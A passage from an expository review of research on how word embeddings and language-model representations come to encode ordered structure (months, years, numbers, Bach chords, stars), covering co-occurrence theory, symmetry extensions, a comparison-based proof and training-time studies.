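### Checks on word vectors and language models

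In vectors built from the Wikipedia counts, the months formed the predicted circle and the years formed the predicted curve. Karkada and colleagues had to leave May out when they calculated the principal components of the months, because the word's other meanings shifted its vector. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that their co-occurrence no longer depends only on how far apart the years are.

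They also treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The 365 dates followed the predicted waves, which is a finer test than using twelve months. For the 48 contiguous US states, which are laid out in two dimensions, the strongest patterns varied gradually across the map.

For the comparison with a language model, they used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took the vector at the last token after each layer. The months again formed a circle and the years a curve. These vectors are contextual representations, not input embeddings. Gemma 2 splits years into digits, so it has no input embedding for 1935. Years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, also had similar vectors, which the theory does not predict.

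When the model received only a month's name, May stayed out of place on the circle of months in every layer. When the prompt made clear that May was a month, its vector moved towards its place on the circle from layer to layer. In the first case, the other months still formed a circle. That circle must come from the tokens themselves, as in Singh's tests on isolated words, so the embedding table may already contain it.

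The proofs do not cover language models, which learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it and their order. Karkada and colleagues argue that the theory should still be relevant because other researchers have found that these models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones. That is a reason to expect similar embeddings, but later training could still rearrange them.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) provides more direct evidence by applying the same approach to categories such as organism, animal and bird. Nava and Wyart found that average co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Given this, the theory predicts that the leading components separate broad groups such as plants and animals first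 and finer ones such as birds and fish later. The researchers found this pattern both in word2vec-type vectors and in the output matrix of Gemma 2B, an earlier Gemma model. That model has tied weights, so the same matrix holds its input embeddings. The theory therefore works for at least one language model's vocabulary vectors, although the test covered categories and not sequences.

### Months that never meet

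Consecutive months might have nearby embeddings because writers often name them together, as in "between March and April", or because they occur with the same other words. Karkada and colleagues separated these explanations by removing all the information about how often months occur with each other.

The researchers describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they edited the matrix, not the text. They set each entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for words that co-occur only as often as chance predicts. A pair that never co-occurred would have an entry of −2. They then built vectors with 1,000 components for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the original entries.

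The order depends on limiting the number of components. If the vectors reproduced the edited matrix exactly, the inner products between months would all be 0, and no two months would be closer than any other two. With only 1,000 components, the vectors can keep only patterns that many words share, and season is one of them. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, while "beach" occurs more with August.

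Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each seasonal word i a peak time t_i in the year. Its probability at time t is P(i)[1 + g(t − t_i)], where g is highest at 0 and falls off on both sides. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,[1 + K(t_i-t_j)]$$

where K measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. The overlap depends only on the time between the peaks, so translation symmetry follows from the model. It also shrinks as the peaks move apart, which is the condition that local order needs.

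According to the model, the erasure had so little effect because the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the erasure changes only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. To check this, the researchers built vectors for the twelve months and just ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs erased, and recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order.

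Numbers could get their order in the same way. For example, 17 and 18 both occur in text about school leavers, and 70 and 71 in text about retirement, so the numbers in each pair could end up close even if they rarely appeared together. Karkada and colleagues mentioned number lines as a case for their theory but did not test it on ordinary numbers. In Fu and colleagues' experiments with altered text, nearby words and nearby numbers both helped to make remainders readable, which suggests that both sources matter for numbers.

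### Other symmetries

In October 2026, an extension of the theory showed more clearly that symmetry and sequence order are different things. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, replaced shifts along a line or ring with any group of symmetries. A group in this sense is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a ball. The assumption is that applying the same transformation g to two words leaves their entry unchanged:

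$$M^{\star}_{g\cdot x,\;g\cdot y} = M^{\star}_{x,y}$$

They proved that the embeddings are then built from the group's irreducible representations, its simplest building blocks, just as the embeddings of the months are built from waves. The text determines only how strong each representation is.

For the months, they repeated the analysis on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The average entry at each distance between months accounted for 87% of the variation among individual pairs. The typical step from one month to the next was 31° around the circle, compared with 30° in a perfect ring.

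Their new case was the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Moving two chords up by the same interval, or mirroring both, hardly changes how often they occur near each other. This symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in the matrix, and the predicted positions closely matched those in the strongest pair of components. The chords lay around the circle of fifths, an arrangement from music theory in which C sits between F and G.

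The chords therefore have a symmetric arrangement, but not in the order of the piano keyboard. In the predicted circle of major chords, C and C sharp, adjacent on the keyboard, are 150° apart, while C and G, seven keys apart, are only 30° apart. Bach moves far more readily between C and G than between C and C sharp, and the embeddings reflect this. Similarly, if writers used round numbers mostly with other round numbers, the theory would place 450 near 550 rather than 451, which matches the neighbour list from GPT-2 medium.

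Storan and colleagues also studied stars and constellations, for which the transformations are rotations of the sky. Other researchers had found that language models place these objects on a sphere. The extended theory predicts finer patterns on top of the sphere, and these patterns appeared in the layers of five of the seven models examined.

The result depended heavily on the source of the statistics. In the Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence had almost no relation to the stars' true positions. It was related to them in four stargazing guides with only 131,000 tokens in total, although the researchers had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because they showed such a relation. The text that creates order may therefore be a small part of a corpus. For numbers, it might be lists, tables and page references, where consecutive values follow one another.

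The researchers point out that many families of words lack this symmetry. They have no proof for language models, only comparisons with layer outputs.

### A line from comparisons

Order can also arise from what a model has to compute. If a model must judge which of two items comes first, the most efficient way to arrange the items may be along a line. Singh proved this for a simplified case and tested it on small Transformers.

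In the proof, each item i has a vector h_i, and a fixed direction w of length 1 turns it into a score s_i = w · h_i. The model knows only the comparisons between adjacent items, and each must come out right by at least a margin γ:

$$s_{i+1}-s_i \ge \gamma$$

Weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, favours the solution with the smallest total squared length, Σ‖h_i‖².

1. Any part of a vector at right angles to w adds length without changing the score. The best solution has no such parts, so all the vectors lie on one line.
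2. The margins put the items in the right order along the line.
3. If a gap is wider than γ, moving the items on both sides towards each other reduces the total. So every gap is exactly γ.
4. Centring the line on zero makes the total as small as possible.

With five items and γ = 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their total squared length is 10. Widening the gap between the third and fourth items to 2 would raise the total to 17.2, even after centring. Evenly spaced points on a line have perfect local order at k = 2, so adjacent comparisons are enough to produce perfect local order in this setting.

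Singh invented sequences of 10, 15 or 20 items, each with its own token, and trained a one-layer Transformer with about 50,000 parameters to predict which of two adjacent items comes first. Singh then tested the model only on non-adjacent pairs. With 15 items, their positions along the first principal component had a correlation of 0.96 with their true ranks, and the model was more confident about pairs that were further apart.

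*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports a similar experiment with seven items. That Transformer was also trained only on adjacent pairs, performed above chance at every distance, and did better on distant pairs and on pairs that included the first or last item.

In Singh's plots, the gaps were wider at the ends of the line than in the middle. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one adjacent comparison each, which lets them drift outwards with less penalty. This explanation contradicts the proof, whose constraints already include one comparison for each end item and two for every other item, and whose solution is still evenly spaced. Moving an end item outwards also raises the total the most, because the end items are furthest from zero. Moving the last of the five items from 2 to 2.5 would raise the total from 10 to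 12.2 after centring.

A better explanation is that the experiment did not use fixed margins. Singh trained with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps rewarding wider gaps, though less and less. How far each gap widens then depends on its cost. With 15 items at positions −7 to 7, widening the last gap means pushing out one item at position 7. Widening the gap between 0 and 1 means pushing out seven items, whose positions add up to 28, so it costs four times as much. The middle gaps therefore stay narrower. (This calculation is not Singh's, but it follows from adding the cross-entropy loss to the same penalty on length.)

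The training history also fits the account poorly. Accuracy on distant pairs rose as the linear arrangement emerged, and both then declined as training continued. If weight decay favoured this arrangement, more training should have preserved it. Singh notes that the proof describes the best solution, not the path of training, and takes all the measurements when accuracy on distant pairs is highest. Still, runs without weight decay never developed the linear arrangement, so weight decay seems to play a part.

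It is unclear how much this contributes to a real language model's embeddings, because ordinary text contains few explicit comparisons between adjacent items. The account also can't explain a ring. If each month had to score at least γ above the one before, including January above December, the twelve differences would add up to at least 12γ, but the differences around a ring always add up to 0. Co-occurrence, by contrast, can explain both the ring of months and the bent curve of ALBERT's numbers.

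### When structure appears in training

In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed the embedding tables of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, through 339 saved stages of training. At each stage, they compared distances between word vectors with other measures of how the words are related, such as human similarity ratings.

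In Pythia, agreement with one set of human ratings came close to its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. Most measures of meaning and grammar had levelled off or peaked by about 15% of training. OLMo gave similar results, except that its grouping of words by part of speech kept improving. This early timing would be expected if simple co-occurrence statistics shape the embeddings first, though the study did not test that explanation.

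The embeddings kept changing afterwards, with words of similar frequency rank moving gradually closer together throughout training. Karkada and colleagues' theory cannot account for this trend, because its matrix adjusts for frequency from the start. In number embeddings, the trend could bring round numbers closer to each other and so weaken local order late in training.

Rare words also kept traces of their random starting vectors. Among the 1,000 most frequent words, only the top 100 had lost all resemblance to their starting arrangement. If the same is true of numbers, an uncommon one such as 847 would keep some of this randomness, and its neighbours would be less reliable than those of 17.

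Pythia's input embeddings seem to depend more on which words can replace each other than on which words appear together. At the end of training, the distances between them had a correlation of 0.56 with ratings of similarity, as between "car" and "truck", but only 0.21 with ratings of relatedness, as between "car" and "road". For GloVe, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. Numbers and months fit this pattern, because 17, for example, can replace 18 in most sentences. The pattern is also consistent with the erasure experiment, in which the months kept their order through the words around them.

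Papadimitriou and Prince did not examine numbers, months or any other sequence, so it is unknown when local order appears. The saved checkpoints of both models are public, and a neighbour test on each would show whether local order appears as early as the rest.
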